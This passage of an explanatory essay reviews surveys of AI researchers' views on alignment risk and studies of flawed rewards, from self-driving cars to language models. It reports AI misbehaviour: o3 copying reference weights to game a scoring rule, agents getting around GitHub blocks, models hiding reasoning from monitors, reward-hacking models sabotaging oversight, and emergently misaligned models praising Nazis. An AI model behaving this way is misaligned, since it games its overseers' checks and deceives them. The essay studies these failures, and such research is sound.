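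Another group of participants mainly ranked the risk lower rather than disputing the arguments. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought humanity faced other dangers at least as serious. These participants could accept the results of any experiment on reward hacking without changing their priorities.

Gates also asked 55 of the participants whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a specific research question or other incentives. Among those who were not interested, some said it was not their problem to solve, and others wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems first. In 2022 Gates could have shown them little from a widely used product, but METR's o3 runs three years later were the kind of example they wanted.

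## What do researchers say when surveyed about alignment and risk?

Field's survey and Gates's interviews each reached only about a hundred people. Other teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, mostly about what they expect from AI and what worries them. Some of the questions describe problems like reward hacking in plain words, so respondents could judge the idea without knowing the technical terms.

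The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with one from 2016. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the working addresses. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so many results are based on 600 to 1,400 answers. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran another round in 2024, and its results are listed as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

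### Getting exactly what you ask for

One set of questions began with a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a sufficiently capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the same problem as the cleaning robot rewarded only for the attic, applied to much more capable systems. In 2023, 41% of respondents called it a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 36% rated it harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% rated it much harder. All these ratings were higher than in 2016.

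The 54% who thought the problem at least very important are close to the 58% of Gates's participants who called the alignment argument valid at some point. Both results suggest that a little over half of researchers take the idea seriously once someone explains it, whether or not they had already heard of alignment.

However, respondents did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher could hold this view and still think the problem important, for example because they expect it to matter only in several decades, or think it so hard that an extra year of work would achieve little.

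Russell's argument is about highly advanced AI, so the answers are less informative about reward hacking in existing systems. An engineer who deals with faulty rewards every week might consider them a nuisance but doubt they will ever be dangerous. Another might be very worried by Russell's argument without realising that the coding model they use is doing something similar.

### What researchers expect of future systems

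In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. They covered matters such as alignment, predictability, trustworthiness and how easily users could get round a system's safeguards. The median answer was at least an "even chance", which the survey defined as 40–60%, for every trait except "take actions to attain power", where it was lower.

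Respondents thought power-seeking less likely than the other traits. This is consistent with Gates's findings, in which many participants doubted that developers would build systems with such incentives. But a median below 50% is still compatible with a lot of concern. The question asked about "at least some" systems, so a respondent could consider power-seeking rare and still give it a high probability. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but this result is not directly comparable because he set no date.

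Two of the questions were about honest explanations. For 2043, respondents gave an even chance that some systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. For 2028, they judged whether users of typical leading systems would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices:

| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
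| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

Some of the difference between the answers for 2028 and 2043 must come from the wording, since it is easier for *some* systems to be trustworthy than for *typical* ones. The difference therefore may not mean that researchers expect the problem to ease between those years.

These answers show that most researchers did not expect to be able to accept a model's account of itself without checking it. Researchers could have given these answers without expecting deception, because a model may simply have no access to its own workings. The survey did not ask whether the errors would tend to favour the model.

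### Support for safety research

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Sampling error can't explain the first increase, even though only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, because the margins of error were about eight and six points. The second increase is small enough to be noise.

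The survey defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, long-term existential risk and public policy. In 2023, half the respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no detectable difference to the answers. Someone who wants more work on medical image classifiers and someone who fears an AI takeover could both have answered "much more". Respondents did not think Russell's problem was especially valuable to work on now, so much of the 70% probably reflects support for safety research in this broad sense.

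### The 5% chance of extinction

The best-known result in the series is that the median researcher gives AI about a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from four questions, and every respondent was supposed to answer the first and one of the other three. The table shows these questions alongside one from O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), who surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024.

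| Survey | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | If machines come to outperform people at every task, how likely is a long-run impact that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | Median 5% |
| Same | How likely are "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Median 5% |
| Same | How likely is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" to cause that outcome? | Median 10% |
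| Same | How likely are AI advances to cause that outcome within the next 100 years? | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The second and third rows are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Yet respondents who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Respondents received one version at random, so the difference is a framing effect. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

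Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but on average did not expect machines to be able to do every *job* until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since jobs consist of tasks. Respondents also gave dates twice as far away when they estimated a probability for each given year as when they estimated a year for each given probability.

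The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds, but their answers varied a lot and shifted between rounds. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

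### The 3% top worry

O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a preprint server since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. An open question about their greatest worry drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control had 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%. The team concluded that researchers mostly view AI as a "normal technology" whose risks come from how people use it.

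This result is compatible with the 5% median because researchers can assign some probability to a catastrophe and still worry more about something else. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation because they already see it every day. The median is then 5%, while the share naming existential risk as their greatest worry is 3%.

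The AI Impacts respondents show both patterns. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were "not set right" ranked seventh when only answers of extreme concern were counted. If Grace's team had asked only for the greatest worry, their result would probably have been much like UCL's.

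Someone can truly believe in a 5% chance of extinction without naming it as their greatest worry. People rarely worry in proportion to probability times harm, and the UCL question did not ask them to. But nothing else on the list is nearly as bad, so respondents' choice of other worries suggests that many of them seldom think about the 5% except when asked for a number.

The 3% also depends on how finely the UCL team divided the answers. They had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, and disempowerment, whereas the AI Impacts questions put extinction and severe disempowerment together. These five categories add up to 12%, but some answers will have counted in more than one, so between 4% and 12% of people named at least one of them. At the upper end, this group would be larger than any single category in the UCL results. Merging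 related categories would also enlarge misuse, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Concern about how people use AI would therefore still come first, but 3% is a low estimate of how many researchers worry most about AI systems that people cannot control.

Very few categories in the UCL results closely match the three failures. The nearest are performance, which covers confident false answers (4.0%), and the difficulty of seeing inside a model (3.8%). No category covers evaluation gaming. In mid-2024 few researchers had seen a widely used model cheat on a task, and people asked to name one worry about AI as a whole tend to choose broad social problems over technical ones anyway.

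Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Gates had found the same pattern two years earlier, when researchers were rarely concerned unless they believed in AGI.

An older survey of language researchers used a third wording, which can again give a different impression of the field. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance might agree or disagree, depending on whether they consider that chance plausible. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population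 answered, and they did so before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that its surveys exclude other ways of thinking about risk and reveal very little about the field's diversity and uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

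The first part of this criticism is fair. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting history, and the framing effects show that many respondents had no settled number in mind. Grace and colleagues also warn that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The charge about diversity is weaker, because they published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and asked about misinformation, inequality, bias and several other harms.

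Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes another critic, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who objected to questions that told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

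The assumption affects how to interpret answers to the first question. A researcher who gives such machines a 40% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of ending in disaster if they do, puts the overall chance of disaster from them at 2%. But the other three questions do not make this assumption, and their medians were no lower. Dietterich's objection therefore applies to how people may quote one of the figures, but does not explain where the 5% comes from.

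Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that even poor forecasts are informative, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and the surveys refute this. She adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are usually better than a single unstated one. She also admits that respondents may have had very different disasters in mind, and that reporting them all as extinction risk can be misleading.

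Grace's criticism of the UCL survey is mainly about who answered. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own survey, and notes that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias and left out 20% of the completed surveys. The UCL paper gives a rate of 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7,595 people (7.6% of those invited) began the survey, but the analysis uses only 4,260 responses (4.3%). The lower figure is more relevant because the results come from those people. Grace also complained that the team was not transparent about how it selected people, but the 2026 paper describes this in enough detail that the complaint no longer seems fair.

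The UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders. They acknowledge some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they respond to the comparison with forecasting surveys by saying that the answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions. This is a reasonable defence of asking an open question, but non-response is still a problem, because the list of perceptions is also skewed if people with a particular worry are keener to reply.

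Grace's own survey has the same weakness to a smaller degree. Her invitations mentioned "the future of AI progress" and not risk, and nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Her team also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which is a reason for caution in applying the results to company staff. However, academics and industry researchers in the survey gave the same median answer on extinction, 5%.

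The AI Impacts FAQ calls it highly implausible that people motivated by fear of AI produced the 5%. But a moderate difference between those who replied and those who did not would be enough to lower it. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. The median for everyone contacted stays at 5% or more only if

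$$0.15 \times 58\% + 0.85 \times x \geq 50\%,$$

which requires *x* to be at least about 49%. A gap of nine or ten points between the two groups would therefore bring the median below 5%. Bringing it all the way to zero would take a gap of at least 16 points, because at least 64% of respondents gave such outcomes some chance. The exact figure of 5% is thus less secure than the finding that a large share of researchers do not dismiss the risk.

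### Does thinking about the risk increase concern?

Most of the 671 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues attributed concerns about future AI risks largely to misunderstandings of AI research, with 44% answering "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Field also points to a lack of knowledge, but hypothesises that it explains researchers' lack of concern, because they are unfamiliar with alignment research.

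The surveys partly test Field's view. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, on a scale from being unable to remember thinking about it to having a particular interest in the subject. Those who had thought about it a little or very little gave a median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

Grace uses this result to argue that committed worriers did not drive the headline figure, and it is good evidence for that. It fits poorly with the idea that knowledge drives concern, because people who had barely considered the subject should then have been noticeably less worried than average. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal did give a higher median, 9%. So thought and concern are somewhat associated, as in Field's data, but respondents who had thought little about the subject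 still showed a good deal of concern.

The figures for the broader question about extremely bad outcomes are less clear because two tables in the paper's appendix contradict each other. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median was 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The first table is probably wrong. It implies that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the entire sample answered 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 people outside the two groups could have given an answer that high.

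Grace and colleagues note that the gap between 5% and 9% may exist because worried people think about the subject more. How much people have thought about the subject is also a poor measure of what they know, since someone could spend years considering how smarter machines will affect wages without learning what a proxy reward is.

A 5% answer is also hard to interpret when the respondent cannot remember thinking about the question. It may just be a conventional way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that members of the public gave extinction risks almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events before answering, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a person who meant a tiny number would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that AI researchers are used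 to numbers. She is probably right about rounding, but her reply does not show that respondents had any number in mind before she asked, and it seems likely that many in the least reflective group did not.

Researchers may also misjudge how much their colleagues disagree. When Grace's team asked respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot", yet the forecasts ranged from a few years to many decades. If most researchers assume their views are fairly typical, they have little reason to discuss the disagreement, which may help weakly held opinions persist.

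### Opinion since 2024

All these answers predate METR's work on o3 and the other cases of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. Concern appears to have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

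The closest earlier figure is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and a faster one by 39%. The difference between this 35% and the figure of more than half three years later does not measure a trend, because the 2023 question concerned all AI progress and did not include stopping it as an option. Support for a slowdown also does not necessarily reflect worry about alignment, since a researcher might want one to protect jobs or to give regulators time.

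Other recent evidence comes from groups that are not representative samples of the field. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that AI is a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology, though people who specialise in a danger are likely to rate it as serious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow automated AI research if necessary, but the signatures do not show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

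### What beliefs reveal about understanding

Even a perfectly representative survey of these beliefs would provide little evidence of how well researchers understand the failures. Two engineers could both call Russell's problem very important, even if only one could have predicted that cheating would take over in the earlier toy example. A third might call it unimportant because they find such loopholes easily and assume everyone else does too.

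Forecasts are somewhat more informative because events can prove them wrong. The question about honest explanations in 2028, for example, will have an answer, and researchers who were right for good reasons will have shown some understanding of how models report on themselves. But most forecasts in these surveys are about what AI will be able to do, and very few are about how training or testing will go wrong.

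One of the capability questions has a loophole. Grace and colleagues asked when an AI would be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model without help, and respondents gave this at least a 50% chance by 2028. For the milestone to count, the fine-tuned model had to improve on a benchmark chosen in advance. An AI that trained the model on the benchmark's answers would satisfy this definition, much as o3 satisfied METR's scoring rule by copying weights. Readers can't tell from a forecast of 2028 whether the respondent noticed the loophole.

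## Can practitioners spot a flawed reward and predict what it will teach?

The rewards practitioners write show what they understand better than their beliefs about future AI do, because anyone with a reward's formula can work out what it favours. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a review of 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They included every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and studied ten of the 19 closely, usually with help from those papers' authors.

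### A crash that scores better than staying parked

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for a reward function, the formula that turns events into points. One check tests whether the function correctly ranks two outcomes whose order any sensible person would agree on. In their example, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination should score lower than a car that stays parked.

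The researchers who built CARLA, a driving simulator, gave one point for every metre of progress and 0.05 points for every km/h of added speed. They deducted two points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway therefore earns

$$500 + (0.05 \times 60) - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501.$$

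A parked car earns nothing, so the crash wins by 501 points. Here are the totals for CARLA and four other papers:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper's appendix prints −516 for the crash in the crowd, but its own formula gives −2,342, and its later results depend on that figure.)

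The crash scored higher in seven of the nine papers that allowed the calculation. One of the seven was about a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody. The other eight papers were about ordinary driving, and the crash scored higher in six of them.

The intersection and crowd rewards passed this check but did badly on a stricter one, which measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally well when

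$$p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked}),$$

where G is the total score. For the intersection, 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p is about 0.83. A car that crashes once for every five successful crossings would score as well as one that never moves. In the crowd, the equivalent is one crash for every 25 successful trips, but each trip is only 40 metres long, so the car could crash about once per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds crash 2,000 times less often than that.

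These rewards can still produce decent driving. In CARLA, arriving earns twice as much as crashing, so training favours arriving. The flaw matters when a car can't yet arrive reliably. A car that crashes on half its trips averages 752 points, far more than it would get by staying parked, so an engineer who goes only by the score has no reason to keep it off the road.

CARLA's collision penalty would have to exceed 501 points to rank the parked car above the crash, and reach about two million to hold the car to the safety record of a drunk teenager. A low penalty could still be a deliberate compromise, because an untrained driving agent that loses two million points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest starting with a competent driver or raising the penalty gradually during training.

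At least 13 of the 19 driving papers based the reward on driving habits as well as results, for example by penalising lane changes. Engineers do this to speed up learning, and call it reward shaping, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these 13 papers closely and found that only two acknowledged the shaping and only one discussed its drawbacks. Authors may know more than they put in a paper.

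All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They chose a reward, watched how the car drove, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This method would catch a car that drives in circles to collect points, and Knox and colleagues found no loopholes that blatant. The method is much less likely to reveal that a reward allows one crash per kilometre, because engineers judge the reward by watching the car rather than examining the formula.

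### Reward designers at work

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people think as they design a reward, which a published reward does not show. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The team then recruited 30 people at four American research universities, including 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates, to design a reward while thinking aloud. Each had an hour and received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

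Participants had to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose how many points the agent gets per step in each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

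A sound reward was easy to write: one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose highest-scoring strategy failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

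One participant's reward gave −0.05 points for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. The flaw is that an agent can collect the half point for being only hungry by standing at the water and drinking, which earns a little under 0.5 points per step. If the food is three steps from the water, going back and forth between them earns about 0.6 points per step on average, so the agent will eat. If the food is nine steps away, the agent usually gets thirsty before it arrives and the average falls to about 0.4, so it does best by staying at the water and never eating.

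The same participant had described this problem aloud, saying that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go" because the agent would stay at the water. The participant's own reward still had the flaw, though the insight may have come too late to use. The positions of the food and water changed at random with each new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the reward fail.

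Booth and colleagues traced most of the invalid rewards to participants scoring each state separately. They found that 83% of participants ranked the four states from worst to best and chose numbers to match. But reinforcement learning maximises the total reward, so a mildly good state that an agent can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. The boat in the racing game circled for power-ups for the same reason. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up.

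The study also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward, tuning it so closely to one algorithm that it worked badly with others. This result is less convincing because the test gave many chances to find a difference. The team retested every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one on any of the three by at least about four steps without hunger out of 200. Participants were also competing to train the best agent with an algorithm of their choice, so they had no reason to care how their reward worked with others.

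The team's simulations are better evidence that overfitting is a danger. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, then changed how heavily the agents discounted future rewards and ranked the functions again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07. If an engineer keeps whichever reward performs best, that choice may therefore reflect the training settings more than the reward itself.

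With only 30 participants, the 53% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and most participants were students. Frontier-lab staff have more experience and more than an hour to write a reward, but their tasks are much harder than finding food on a grid.

### Rewards for language models

Engineers who train language models usually train a reward model on human ratings, have another language model act as a judge, or write automatic checks such as software tests, rather than setting a few numbers by hand. Wang and colleagues, at Fudan University, describe a typical weakness of each method. Reward models can favour an authoritative tone because human raters tended to like it, AI judges pass on their own blind spots, and automatic checks accept a right answer however the model reached it.

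According to Rogero, who reviewed the evidence on reward hacking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures from a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures, and OpenAI then used such answers to train new models, which spread the habit. Someone could have found the flaw by scoring the same answer with and without a goblin, but only if they had thought to test for goblins.

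The same is true of METR's fine-tuning task. Anyone who compares an honest script with one that copies the reference weights will quickly see that the scoring rule favours copying, but someone has to think of the copying script first. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this difficulty for self-driving cars. It found no comprehensive method for validating rewards other than Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and calls it impractical to check by hand that a reward never encourages unwanted behaviour in such a complex domain.

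With language models, the engineer also has to anticipate how the model will respond to a fix. Rogero describes how the team behind Qwen, a family of Chinese models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its agents then tried other commands that got around the block.

### A result that researchers did not expect

Even an engineer who knows that training data is flawed may mispredict what a model will learn from it. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for a program and received one with a security hole that nobody mentioned. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also praised Nazis and said that AIs should enslave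 humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

The model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when they trained on secure code, and largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore mattered more than the security holes.

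The team found the effect by accident. They had trained the model for a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked it to rate its alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they checked whether it really was misaligned.

Before publishing, they tested whether other researchers could have predicted the result. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, explained the method in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes. Researchers who did not know the findings read a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed with other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

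This design is much better than asking people afterwards. Once the paper was out, many people on social media called the result obvious, but Evans could reply that researchers had not expected it when asked beforehand. Mixing the real results with decoys also kept respondents from guessing which ones the team had found.

The test is weaker as a measure of how well researchers understand training in general. Evans called it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. It also used surprise ratings rather than probabilities, and even a well-calibrated researcher can be surprised. A researcher who gives each of 20 possible results a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen, and will be surprised by whichever one does. Detailed results, such as a model expressing admiration for Hitler, are nearly always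 surprising because a misaligned model could say so many other things.

Betley's team ran the survey because their own finding had surprised them, and a survey about an unremarkable experiment would have made researchers look far better at prediction. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, calls the survey result evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". The gap was real in this case, but a single experiment chosen because its result was surprising can't show how often researchers are wrong.

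Some people had predicted part of it. One commenter had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but was still surprised by the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about misaligned AI, wrote that he would not have predicted this outcome. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

### A fairer test of prediction

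A fairer test would ask practitioners for probabilities on many experiments, including dull ones, chosen before anyone knew the results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for AI forecasters in *Alignment Forecasting*. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour before and after, including deception and reward hacking. The forecaster gets a description of the model and the data, and estimates the chance that training will significantly increase a given behaviour. The behaviour increased significantly in about 22% of the test cases.

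Leading AI models were poor at the task when asked directly. Chen and colleagues scored them by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured system reached 0.80. It uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encourages bad behaviour, then turns the ratings into a forecast with a simple statistical formula. Breadth mattered most, so a forecaster who checks the data only for deception will miss cases where the data seems to come from a generally malicious author.

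The study included no human forecasters, so we don't know whether people would do better or worse. The same questions would be a good test for practitioners, although they measure a model's behaviour by its multiple-choice answers, which may differ from what it does in a real conversation. In the team's tests, removing training examples that the system flagged usually improved the multiple-choice results but had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

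Specialists know more about emergent misalignment than they did in early 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also by using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Inside the models, they found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters, and could increase or reduce the misalignment by strengthening or weakening that pattern. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

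But when the OpenAI team trained a model that hacked its reward on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. Anthropic later found much broader misalignment in a similar experiment. Even with two good studies to consult, an engineer who discovers a loophole in a coding reward can't be sure how far the misalignment will spread.

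The theory is also incomplete. In mid-2026 Evans said researchers still had no full explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises follow-up studies for mostly presenting new cases as chance discoveries, with no shared principles to guide the search.

### What specialists know about reward hacking

Rogero's September 2026 review usefully summarizes what specialists know about reward hacking itself. MIRI has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so it has a reason to stress bad news, but the review also includes results that don't simply point to growing danger. The best-supported findings are that more capable models use more sophisticated hacks, that training reinforces successful hacks, and that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking.

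Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's Claude models, but they hacked less on SpecBench. One reason may be that the researchers chose problems of different difficulty, since a model that solves standard problems honestly may start cheating on harder versions.

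Specialists also use remedies that they only partly understand. In inoculation prompting, engineers tell a model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with disobedience. Rogero reports that this works better than several alternatives, but has gaps, and that nobody fully understands why it helps. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal hacks, but if engineers also penalise the model for what the monitor finds, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

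Newer research examines whether models learn something more general than individual tricks. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as training progressed. The evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers had to plant the beliefs. If the result holds more widely, closing one loophole will not remove a model's tendency to look for others.

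In principle, more varied training could strengthen such a tendency. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 1,000 tasks. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one task at most ten times, but it can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 attempts. In this example, variety would discourage narrow tricks but could encourage the general habit. An engineer who considered only the narrow tricks might reasonably expect variety to prevent hacking.

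### Ignorance, difficulty or choice

Reward hacking still happens years after researchers first described it. Engineers may not see the flaws in the rewards they write, may be unable to write better ones, or may know about the flaws and accept the consequences.

Ignorance most likely explains Booth and colleagues' results. Most participants submitted a flawed reward, even though a sound one was available and using it had no downside. The researchers think people scored each moment and forgot that rewards add up, a misunderstanding that teaching could probably correct.

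Difficulty is a better explanation for language models, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Any practical score leaves out some of what people want, so some hacking is likely however well engineers understand it. A competent reviewer could still have caught many of the loopholes.

Rewards for self-driving cars are harder to classify. A tiny collision penalty may have been an oversight, or an engineer may have kept it small so that the car would learn to move at all. Keeping it small would be sensible in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

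Records made before training would help distinguish these explanations. An engineer could list the loopholes they expect and estimate how much work it would take to close each one. If the model later exploits a loophole on the list, the engineer knew about it and accepted the risk. If the loophole isn't on the list, other experts could examine the original reward without being told what the model did, because almost any loophole looks obvious once a model has used it. If they find it quickly, the engineer's ignorance is the more likely explanation. If they miss it too, the loophole was probably hard to spot.

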